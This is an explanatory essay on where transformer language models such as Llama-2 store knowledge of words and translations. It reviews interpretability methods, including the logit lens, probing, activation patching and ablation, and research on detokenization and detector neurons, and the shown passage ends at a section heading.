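# Where large language models hold their knowledge of words and translations

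## How a transformer processes a word, and what it means to locate knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Almost all current ones are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 that passes the text through a stack of similar layers. Training on very large text collections gives the model lexical knowledge, which here means knowledge of a word's form, meanings, associations and equivalents in other languages. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters to improve the model's predictions, and whatever the model learns about flowers or French is stored somewhere in those parameters. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, and it includes attempts to locate particular pieces of knowledge in the network.

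In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 translation prompts ending in lines such as `Français: "fleur" - 中文: "`, where 中文 means "Chinese". Four French words with their Chinese translations come before this line (one pair is *neige*, "snow", and 雪), and the right continuation is 花, "flower". Llama-2 is a family of open models from 2023 whose training text was almost 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese.

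Lexical knowledge supplies only part of that answer. The model also needs language-level information, in this case that it should write Chinese. That follows from the labels and the four examples, whatever the fifth word is. If *eau* ("water") replaces *fleur*, the answer becomes 水, which is still Chinese. If German replaces the Chinese side of the whole prompt, the answer becomes *Blume*, which still means "flower". When removing a component spoils the answer, that component could have been supplying either the meaning or the output language, and we can't tell which from the removal alone.

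### From text to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary, which number 32,000 in Llama-2. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and the cuts are not always where a reader would make them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). To avoid split words in the output, Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the probabilities of 花 and "flower" can be read directly from the model's output.

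A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 5,120 in the 13-billion model and 8,192 in the 70-billion one. From there the vector at each token position passes through 32, 40 or 80 layers respectively. No layer replaces it. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

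h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows by writing out the sum. Because the vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

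Attention heads move information between positions. They are necessary for the specimen prompt because the model predicts 花 at the last position, the opening quotation mark after 中文, and the embedding of a quotation mark contains nothing about flowers. A head at that position compares the vector there with the vectors at all earlier positions and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted mix of the earlier vectors, transformed by its own matrices, to the residual stream. A head that puts most of its weight on *fleur* copies something about *fleur* to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

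Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at *fleur* contains nothing from the final 中文. It may still contain a good deal of information about Chinese, because the four examples above it have already shown the pattern. The architecture therefore allows the model to translate either at the position of *fleur* or only at the last position, and experiments are needed to determine which it does.

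The other half of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a feed-forward block that works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons. In simplified notation:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ, with aⱼ = g(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the vector at the current position, kⱼ is neuron j's pattern of input weights, and g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The number aⱼ is the neuron's activation value, and wⱼ is its output vector. (Llama models compute aⱼ from two input patterns instead of one, but the sum has the same form.) After training, kⱼ and wⱼ stay fixed, and only the activation values change from prompt to prompt. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons rarely fit neatly into the well-known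 interpretation of MLPs as key-value memories, in which kⱼ is like a dictionary's entry word and wⱼ is like its definition.

After the last layer the model converts the vector h at the last position into the output distribution:

output distribution = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard length and applies learned weights. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the vector yields one score, or logit, per token. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. If 花 has the highest logit, it is the most probable next token.

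Since h is a sum, the logit for 花 is also a sum if the rescaling factor in norm is held at its actual value. Each attention head and MLP has its own term, which is its direct contribution to the logit. These terms leave out indirect contributions, which can be large. For example, a head in layer 10 that fetches *fleur* for an MLP in layer 15 to use may add nothing directly to the logit for 花.

### Reading a state without changing it

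The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the final step early. The logit lens does exactly that. For the vector hₗ at layer l, it computes:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

This gives one probability distribution for each layer and position. On the example prompt, the English "flower" is more probable than 花 at Llama-2-7B's intermediate layers, but 花 becomes more probable at later layers.

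Such readings are more reliable in some models and layers than in others. Training fits W_U only to the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers and treats the output as a sign that something is decodable, not as causal evidence. The lens can also miss information because it shows only what already points towards particular output tokens. Lincroft and colleagues observe that later computation may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) classes such projections onto the vocabulary as screening tools that take little compute and give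 mainly correlational evidence.

To train a probe, researchers record the activations at one site for many labelled inputs, train a small classifier to predict the label from them, and score it on inputs it has not seen. The method does not depend on the vocabulary. For instance, a researcher could test whether the vector at *fleur* can be used to predict that the word names a plant. The researcher has to think of the property first, a limitation that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as inherent to the method. Another problem is that a powerful enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. The usual check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this difference and keeping the probe as simple as the question allows.

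Even a clean probe result doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar case in a synthetic experiment with neural networks. Probes recovered a property considerably above chance, even though it occurred as random noise, unrelated to the task the network was learning.

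### Changing a state and measuring the answer

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In our example, a researcher runs the prompt that ends in *eau* and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the *fleur* prompt again, overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output moves from 花 towards 水. The same test is repeated for other layers, positions and components.

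Patching can only trace the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt finds where the model keeps track of the prompt's language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark and recalls the city. Similarly, an *eau*/*fleur* pair can reveal the sites that distinguish water from flower but will miss every component that helps make the answer Chinese, since those components do the same thing in both runs. A pair that keeps *fleur* and changes the target language can reveal those components but will miss the sites that distinguish water from flower.

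The direction of copying determines what an experiment tests. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a site is sufficient to restore an answer. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether a site is necessary to keep one. For example, the clean run could be the *fleur* prompt, and the corrupted run a prompt with a different word and target language, so that the model answers *Wasser*, German for "water". If one site carries the meaning and another carries the choice of language, copying only the clean meaning into the corrupted run should produce *Blume*, and copying only the clean language choice should produce 水. Neither site restores 花 alone, so an experimenter who looks only for 花 would conclude that neither matters. Noising would detect both sites, because replacing either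 one in the clean run destroys 花.

Ablation disables a component without needing a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zeros, runs the prompt and records the drop in the probability of 花. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods remove everything the component was doing, including work unrelated to flowers, and give the later layers an input unlike those they received in training.

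Ablation can also test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In amnesic probing, researchers take the direction that a probe uses to predict a property, remove it from the activations, and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, provided that the procedure removed nothing else.

All of these measurements require researchers to make choices that can affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that corrupting the prompt or measuring the output differently could change which components appeared to matter. Two papers may therefore disagree about a location because they used different methods.

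### Four things that "located here" can mean

Suppose a paper reports that a model's knowledge of *fleur* is located in some head or layer. The statement could mean any of the following:

- The information is readable at the site. A probe or the logit lens recovers it there.
- Changing the site changes the answer. Patching in the state from the *eau* run turns 花 into 水.
- The answer needs the site. With the site disabled, the model no longer produces 花.
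- The site's weights store the knowledge. The parameters there hold the pairing of *fleur* with 花, as opposed to passing on a signal that comes from elsewhere.

The pond example already separates readability from the other properties. An invented circuit shows how a site can change the answer even when the model doesn't need that site to answer correctly. Head A detects *fleur* and adds 3 to the logit of 花. On the *eau* prompt, it adds 3 to the logit of 水 instead. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 2.1 to the logit of the correct word if A outputs nothing. The rest of the model gives "flower" a constant logit of 1, and all other tokens can be ignored.

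| Run of the *fleur* prompt | Logit of 花 | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 水 | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 1 | 0 | 花 (84%) |
| A disabled | 2.1 | 1 | 0 | 花 (69%) |
| B disabled | 3 | 1 | 0 | 花 (84%) |
| A and B disabled | 0 | 1 | 0 | "flower" (58%) |
| A patched from the *eau* run | 0 | 1 | 3 | 水 (84%) |

Disabling heads one at a time would suggest that the model needs neither A nor B, because its answer would stay the same each time. Patching A would show that A determines the answer. Both measurements are correct, and the intact model does use A to produce its answer. Barez and colleagues point out that, in amnesic probing generally, an unchanged answer after information is removed does not show that the model wasn't using that information.

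Real models contain heads like B. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. When they ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with output from other prompts, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the correct answer. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. The figure of 2.1 in the table follows their estimate, as Heimersheim and Nanda report it, that the backup restores about 70% of what is lost. McGrath and colleagues also ranked the layers in two ways, by direct contribution to the logit and by the damage that ablation does. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct contribution would suggest, even though it also deprives later layers of input. The two measures correlated poorly except in late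 layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single heads in several model families, using ordinary training text rather than only factual prompts. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting. Part of it occurs because removing one head's contribution changes the length of the residual vector, so the final normalisation rescales all the other contributions. A modest drop after an ablation is therefore hard to interpret, because the head may matter little or may matter a lot but have a substitute.

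Patching can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several assumptions common in patching studies, including that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit such as head B. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention shows that editing a site changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the site is the only mechanism or that it would matter in the same way on other prompts.

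Storage is the hardest of the four to establish. Take the residual stream at the last position, after the final layer. The answer can be read from this vector, replacing it with the vector from another prompt changes the answer completely, and zeroing it destroys the answer. Yet the residual stream cannot store a translation, because it has no weights and holds only a running total computed for the current prompt. Heads and MLPs do have weights, but a milder version of the problem applies to them, because an activation patched in at layer 20 carries along whatever layers 1 to 19 computed from the other prompt.

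In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that where activation patching locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit to change it. If a fact is stored in the layer that patching singles out, that layer should be the best one to edit. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject of the sentence and seeing which MLP layers, when restored, brought the right answer back. They then used an editing method, ROME, to write a false answer into the weights of a single MLP layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, editing success had a slightly negative correlation with the location result (−0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the location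 result raised that to 94.8%.

This undermines the inference that the weights at a site store a fact because changing the site changes the answer. Editing is not a good alternative test of storage either. The editing method ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer that Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Since it can write a new fact at nearly any layer, a successful edit is little evidence of where the old fact was stored.

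A more direct approach is to copy the weights themselves. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a base model and a version of it with further training, copies the parameters of one head or neuron from the trained version into the base, and measures how much of the trained version's internal state this restores on the same input. The paper studied instruction following, not translation. The parameters that did most to restore the state were in shallow layers. Heads in the middle layers mainly collected and routed the signal, and activation patching might mistake such heads for its source. Weight patching can detect only differences between the two models. If both had learned that *fleur* is 花 before the further training, copying weights between them would not show where that knowledge is stored, so testing a translation this way would require two models, only one of which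 has learned it.

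## How word pieces become a word with a meaning

It is hard to show what most parts of a transformer store, but the embedding table is an exception. Its rows are trained parameters, and the model fetches them before any layer runs, so anything a researcher can read from a row is stored in that row. It is less clear how much of a word's meaning the rows contain. They could be arbitrary labels, with later layers supplying all the meaning.

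Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this possibility on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model from 2019 whose table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers each. They sorted the rows into 200 clusters of nearby vectors and read through them. They discounted 74 clusters, most of which contained only word fragments and symbols, and listed 67 others as the clearer cases of grouping by meaning. One of these centres on *legs*, *knee* and *neck*, another on *smell*, *scent* and *aroma*. Other clusters follow spelling or grammar, such as one of words ending in *-ing*. The fragments *ville*, *ley* and *ford*, which end many English place names, also share a cluster.

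Their second test relied less on judging the clusters by eye. Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of English words for pleasantness (valence), concreteness, taboo, the age at which people learn them, and iconicity, which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning. For each cluster, Grindrod and Grindrod calculated how likely its mix of ratings would be if its words had been drawn at random from the rated vocabulary. For 73 of the 200 clusters, the mix on at least one measure would occur by chance fewer than 5 times in 100,000. Sixty clusters stood out for concreteness, 36 for age of learning and 27 for valence, but only 9 for iconicity and 6 for taboo. Two of the taboo results rest on a single rated word each.

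A cluster could stand out in this way without being organised by meaning. Adverbs are presumably less concrete than the average word, so a cluster of adverbs would pass the concreteness test because of grammar alone. Differences in valence are harder to explain by grammar. One cluster centres on *horrible* and *ridiculous* and another on *incredible* and *fantastic*, and all four words are adjectives. In the first cluster, 79% of the rated words fall in the three least pleasant of eight valence bands, compared with 18% of all rated words.

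The clustering shows that the rows of RoBERTa's table hold information about words and don't just label them. Grindrod and Grindrod go further and conclude that language models require a lexical store to process text. Clustering can't show this, because it doesn't measure how much the later layers depend on the information in the table.

### Words without a row of their own

The table has one row per token, so it has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits. One model that Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied receives *goalkeeping* as *goal* and *keeping*. Those pieces hint at the word's meaning, but many pieces don't. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama-2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means "north" or "east". It also splits *Hawaii*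 into two tokens and *hawaii* into four. The model has to work out that these different sequences spell the same word, a process researchers call detokenization.

Llama-2 can't use later pieces when it processes a word piece, so it can combine all the pieces of a word only at the last one. At *goal*, the next piece could just as well be *posts* as *keeping*. At *keeping*, an attention head can copy information from *goal*, and the residual stream there then contains some information about each piece.

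Adding the pieces together isn't enough to recognise the word. The Google DeepMind team explain why with athletes' names, which pose the same problem. Suppose a name's vector is just a first-name part plus a surname part, and a later step scores names by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Then, whatever the weights are:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

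Both sides add up the same four parts. If the two real basketball players score highly, at least one of the mixed-up names must score highly too. A nonlinear step avoids this, and the MLP supplies one. For *goalkeeping*, the simplest possible neuron would compute:

activation = max(0, goal + keeping − 1)

Here "goal" is 1 if the previous piece is *goal* and 0 otherwise, and "keeping" is 1 if the current piece is *keeping* and 0 otherwise. The activation is 1 when *keeping* follows *goal*, and 0 for *bookkeeping* or for *goal* followed by anything else. The neuron's output vector could then add the information the model stores about goalkeeping, including associations that neither piece has alone.

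### Tracing the combination in Llama-2

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compares attention weights in Llama-2-7B for 5,571 two-piece words and for single-token words. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a split word puts much more weight on the piece before it than a single-token word puts on the token before it. That weight then falls by up to about 90%, and in later layers it is lower than for single-token words. This timing suggests that attention collects the pieces early, but the weights alone are not enough to determine what information moved or whether it mattered.

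That requires activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter (2026) applied to the same model in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that have their own token, fed them to the model in two pieces, and compared the results with runs on the intact words. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the intact word's vector, both taken near the end of the network. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The split *po|or* reaches 0.91, but *err|or* only 0.48. Failed splits also produce odd predictions. After *advance|d*, the model predicts *raft* and *iet*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*.

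Since *po|or* and *err|or* end in the same piece, any difference between the two runs at the last position must have come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at *or* from the *po|or* run into the *err|or* run, one layer at a time, and measured how close the result came to *poor*. Across 6,409 such pairs, the effect was largest at layer 1 (the second of 32, counting from zero), where the average similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.69. An unpatched successful split scores 0.91, so this one patch closed 53% of the gap. The model's top prediction also matched the one for the intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%, whereas a patch from an unrelated word gave only 3.9%.

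Attention to the previous token occurs in all kinds of text, so a control experiment used pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to assemble. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for word pairs and 50.8% for split words.

Other pairs share the first piece and differ in the second. *Fo|lder* succeeds (0.94) and *fo|od* fails (0.51). Patching the attention output closes only 1% of the gap, because attention carries nearly the same information from *fo* in both runs. Patching the layer-1 MLP output closes 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one. The claim about attention is very well supported, but the one about the MLP is a little less secure, because the patched MLP output also carries information about the second piece, which later layers could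 be combining with *fo*. Zeroing the layer-1 MLP output lowers the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the MLP in the layer before does similar damage. That is a real loss, but 0.78 is still well above the 0.65 average of the worst fifth of splits, so no single MLP layer does all the combining.

Three attention heads account for most of the effect, but their output is far from a representation of the whole word. Its average cosine similarity to the embedding of the intact word is only 0.053.

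Researchers disagree somewhat over what the MLP then does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an "inner lexicon" in the MLP weights. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because canonicity changes smoothly, with no threshold, when they scale the layer-1 MLP output up or down. I don't think this experiment settles the question, since adding half of a retrieved vector would also move the residual stream part of the way, so a lookup could produce the same smooth curve. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear, because Kaplan and colleagues propose a "soft" lexicon, which builds a word from several vectors and may store it in more than one layer.

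Words with more pieces need more layers. For two-piece words, the state at the last piece after layer 2 is enough to close 80% of the gap. For six-piece words, this takes until layer 6. The middle pieces help pass information along. Corrupting all of them at once lowers canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models, ranging from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and found the same two stages in all of them, but at different depths. In models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama-2, attention has direct access to the distance between two tokens. These models close 80% of the gap for two-piece words within layers 1 to 3. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, such as GPT-2 and OPT, don't reach 80% until layers 5 to 10. Direct access to distance presumably makes it easier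 for an attention head to find the previous token, though Busigin and Pinter say they haven't tested that explanation.

### Detector neurons and shared codes

If MLPs combine word pieces, some neurons should respond to particular combinations. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) looked for such neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models are convenient for this because their neurons have an activation of exactly zero unless something triggers them.

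The study first looked for neurons that detect individual tokens. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to respond to between one and five tokens, fire on at least 95% of their occurrences, and fire on almost nothing else. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these. The tokens that trigger one detector are usually variants of the same word, such as *school*, *School*, *schools* and *schooling* for a neuron in layer 10. Different layers mostly cover different tokens, so the largest model has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer but more than 10,000 overall.

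The *school* neuron's output vector raises the scores of plausible next words such as *district* but, more surprisingly, lowers the score of *school* itself. Over 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. Some neurons therefore remove a token's identity from its vector as that vector turns into a prediction of the next token.

A token detector ignores earlier text, so it can't assemble *goalkeeping*. An n-gram detector could, because it responds to a specific sequence of two or more tokens. Voita and colleagues also report that larger models have more neurons specialised for two- and three-token sequences, and that each layer covers mostly new sequences. Their counts of when neurons fire show that the neurons are selective, but give little evidence of how much the model depends on any one of them.

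Giving every word and phrase its own neuron would take very many neurons, and smaller models don't seem to do it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to one of 21 compounds, such as "social security", but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that looked almost perfect, but on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

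Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each fire with strength 1 on "social security" and on various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a later component can use the sum to detect the phrase. In a real model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fire on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". Their summed activations still separate "social security" almost perfectly from all the other token combinations observed.

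Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. Features that share neurons usually interfere with each other. Word recognition keeps this interference low because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so the others that share its neurons are absent. Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights that superposition is much heavier in the first quarter of the layers than in later ones.

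The Google DeepMind team asked whether the combination happens in one step, with each neuron separately detecting a pair of tokens and adding everything the model knows about it. They studied two-token athletes' names and the sport each athlete plays, and reduced the relevant part of the model to five consecutive MLP layers that name the right sport for 86% of a filtered set. The one-step account failed several tests:

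- If every neuron worked directly from the tokens, the five layers would not need each other's output. Cutting the connections between them made performance significantly worse.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The team compared nine facts and found a moderate correlation for only one pair, both of which were years.
- The neurons that contribute directly to the answer do respond more to the correct pair of names than the two names separately would predict. But the neuron's own nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of that extra response, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

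These are names of people, and the sport a person plays is a fact about the world more than part of a word's meaning, so the details may not carry over to ordinary vocabulary. Still, the results suggest that the single *goalkeeping* neuron in the formula above is an idealisation. The team did find one fairly interpretable neuron, which fires more on baseball players than on other athletes, and removing it makes the model worse at predicting baseball. But that neuron also fires on *goal* in the phrase "football goalkeeping".

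### The inner lexicon and token erasure

Busigin and Pinter's method compares each word with a single-token version of itself, so it can't be applied to words that the tokenizer always splits. Kaplan and colleagues used a test that doesn't need a single-token version. They took the vector at a word's last piece, inserted it as an input embedding in a prompt asking Llama-2-7B to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote out all the pieces. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model did so for 64% of multi-token words, even though it had never seen those vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, and they suggest that such words may be missing from the inner lexicon.

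A model could in principle repeat a word by spelling out pieces it knows nothing about, so repetition shows that the vector identifies the word but not that it contains the meaning. A further experiment by Kaplan and colleagues makes mere spelling less likely. They converted these vectors into new vocabulary entries, training two small adjustment matrices and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model's overall accuracy in predicting the next token barely changed, going from 52.2% to 51.9%. It fell to 47.3% when they instead built the entries by averaging the embeddings of the pieces. The vector at the last piece therefore contains something useful for prediction that this average lacks.

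The same model can often recover a misspelt word. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in single-token words, which usually breaks them into unfamiliar pieces. For about 40% of the corrupted words, the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the correct spelling. Results were best in the middle layers.

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to read the current token, and the tokens just before it, from the vector at each position. At most positions, the probes remain accurate well into the network. But at the last token of a multi-token word or name, their accuracy drops sharply in the early layers, even for the token at that position. The researchers call this effect token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model has converted the tokens into one lexical unit.

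They then tried to use erasure to list the words a model knows. For each nearby token, they measured:

drop = probability the probe assigns to the token at layer 1 − probability at layer 9

A sequence's score rises when tokens inside it become less readable and falls when tokens outside it do. Llama-2 cuts *Calgary* into *Cal*, *g* and *ary*. If *Cal* becomes unreadable at the position of *g*, the score of the full sequence rises, but the score of *g|ary* falls because it leaves out *Cal*. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles, so it gives a very incomplete list of the words the model knows. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, although others were plausible units such as "gold medalists".

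"Erasure" is also a slightly misleading name. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, the same model can often regenerate every piece from the one vector, even at layers where erasure is already under way. So some of the information about the pieces must remain, probably in a changed form that Feucht and colleagues' linear probes, trained on ordinary running text, can't read. The OPT neurons that suppress their own triggers might explain part of this, but they belong to a different family of models and act on single tokens whether or not these end a longer word.

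### The depth at which meaning is readable

Before the current generation of models, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) studied where lexical knowledge sits in BERT. For *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, they extracted word vectors from 12-layer BERT models for six languages, including English, Finnish and Chinese. BERT learns by filling in masked words and, like RoBERTa, reads the text on both sides of each position. The researchers fed in words without context, averaged the vectors over pieces and layers, and tested the result on five lexical tasks. The vectors' similarities had a correlation of 0.561 with human judgements of word similarity when the average stopped at layer 6, and 0.218 when it covered the top six layers. The lower layers were also better for matching words to their translations once the two languages' vectors had been aligned (0.432 against 0.230,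 where 1 is perfect).

The lower layers were therefore the better source, but averaging several layers worked better than using any single one, and the best layer at which to stop averaging varied with the task and the language. The embedding layer often worked poorly on its own. This fits the clustering in RoBERTa's embedding table, where some meaning is present at the input and the first few layers may still add a lot.

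For Llama-2-7B, the answers depend heavily on the test. All of these results concern the same 32-layer model:

| Test | Position | Depth and result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a split word will combine successfully (Busigin and Pinter) | Last piece | Already 0.94 at layer 2, where 0.5 is chance |
| Have the model repeat a multi-token word from one vector (Kaplan and colleagues) | Last piece | Best at layers 5 to 7, 64% |
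| Tell real words from shuffled pieces (Kaplan and colleagues) | Last piece | Best at layer 13, 89% |
| Tell real words from shuffled pieces (Kaplan and colleagues) | Second-last piece | 61% |
| Find the intact word's embedding nearest to the vector of a split word (Kaplan and colleagues) | Last piece | Best at layer 15, over 80% |

These tests measure different properties, so it would be a mistake to average their results into one location for word meaning. A vector at layer 2 may contain enough for later layers to finish the word without yet resembling the finished word. Repetition requires a vector that the model can process as an input. The nearest-embedding test is stricter, since the vector has to be closer to one particular row of the embedding table than to any other. Its success rate falls again after layer 15, possibly because the state is turning into a prediction of the next token.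 Busigin and Pinter can still compare words at layer 30 because they compare two late states with each other, and these can match even when neither still resembles an input embedding.

Some properties also need more context than others. The sense of an ambiguous word depends on the sentence, and earlier work cited by Vulić and colleagues found that BERT's higher layers separate senses more finely. Vulić and colleagues themselves looked for what a word's uses have in common, which favours lower layers.

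The position matters most in models that process text from left to right. In the word/nonword test, Kaplan and colleagues used only words of three or more pieces for the second-last position, and the score there was much lower than at the last piece. In a real word, the combination of the second-last piece with the pieces before it is just as familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the 89%. At the second-last position, the model hasn't yet processed the end of the word. Averaging over pieces is reasonable in BERT, where every piece can draw on all the others, but in Llama-2 it would mix a finished word with unfinished ones.

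As with other probes, the 89% result for telling words from nonwords does not show that Llama-2 uses the distinction. The classifier compared raw distances between vectors, so it could be relying on an incidental property such as the vectors' length. The Google DeepMind team found that early MLPs produce larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. If Llama-2's early MLPs also produce larger outputs for words than for nonwords, the classifier could pick up the difference even if no later layer responds to it.

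Kaplan and colleagues disabled parts of the process to test more directly whether the model uses it. They split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing*. At the last piece, they removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5% of the layers, yet the share of words they could recover from the model's state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs made almost no difference. The test is partly circular, because they read the model's internals in the same way to choose what to remove and to measure the effect.

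A second version avoids that problem by checking the model's answers. The researchers split country names into two pieces and asked for the capital. The model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name. The 33-point difference is good evidence that Llama-2 relies on the outputs resembling the name to answer the question, at least for names it normally receives as a single token.

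## Related words that become active with a target word

When *dog* becomes active in a model, related words usually do too. For example, if the state at the last position of the prompt "My favourite animal is" gives *dog* the highest logit, *puppy* and the French *chien* will probably also score above an unrelated word such as *table*. These high scores don't necessarily show what the model associates with dogs, because *puppy* can score highly for several reasons, some of them unrelated to any stored link between the two words.

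### Why *puppy* scores highly when *dog* does

The logit of *puppy* is the dot product of its unembedding row with the normalised final state, which may contain features that several words share. If one direction in that state represents "canine", and the rows of *dog*, *puppy* and *chien* all point partly along it, then a component that writes this direction into the state raises all three logits. Such a component holds knowledge about dogs in general rather than about the English word *dog*.

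Similar rows can produce the same pattern. Suppose a component adds exactly the row for *dog* to the state, scaled so that the logit of *dog* rises by 3. If all rows have the same length and the cosine similarity between the rows for *dog* and *puppy* is 0.4, the logit of *puppy* rises by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, even though the component has added nothing specific to puppies. Training tends to give similar rows to words that occur in similar contexts, so shared features and similar rows usually occur together. Even so, if the logit of *puppy* rises by much more than 1.2, the component must have added something besides the row for *dog*.

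Related words sometimes score well because a prompt has several right answers. People complete "My favourite animal is" in many ways, and a model that predicts text well divides its probability among them, so *cat* and *horse* score well alongside *dog*. Alternatives that scored well because of this uncertainty should score lower on a prompt with one good answer, such as "The English word for *chien* is". In a translation prompt, high scores for both *dog* and *chien* may reflect uncertainty about the output language even when the meaning is clear.

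Earlier text can also make a related word more active, an effect that psychologists call priming. If the prompt mentions a kennel a few sentences earlier, attention heads can copy information from *kennel* to the last position, where it may make *puppy* more active. To test for priming, a researcher can keep the final sentence and change only the text before it.

### Reading a neuron's output vector as a list of words

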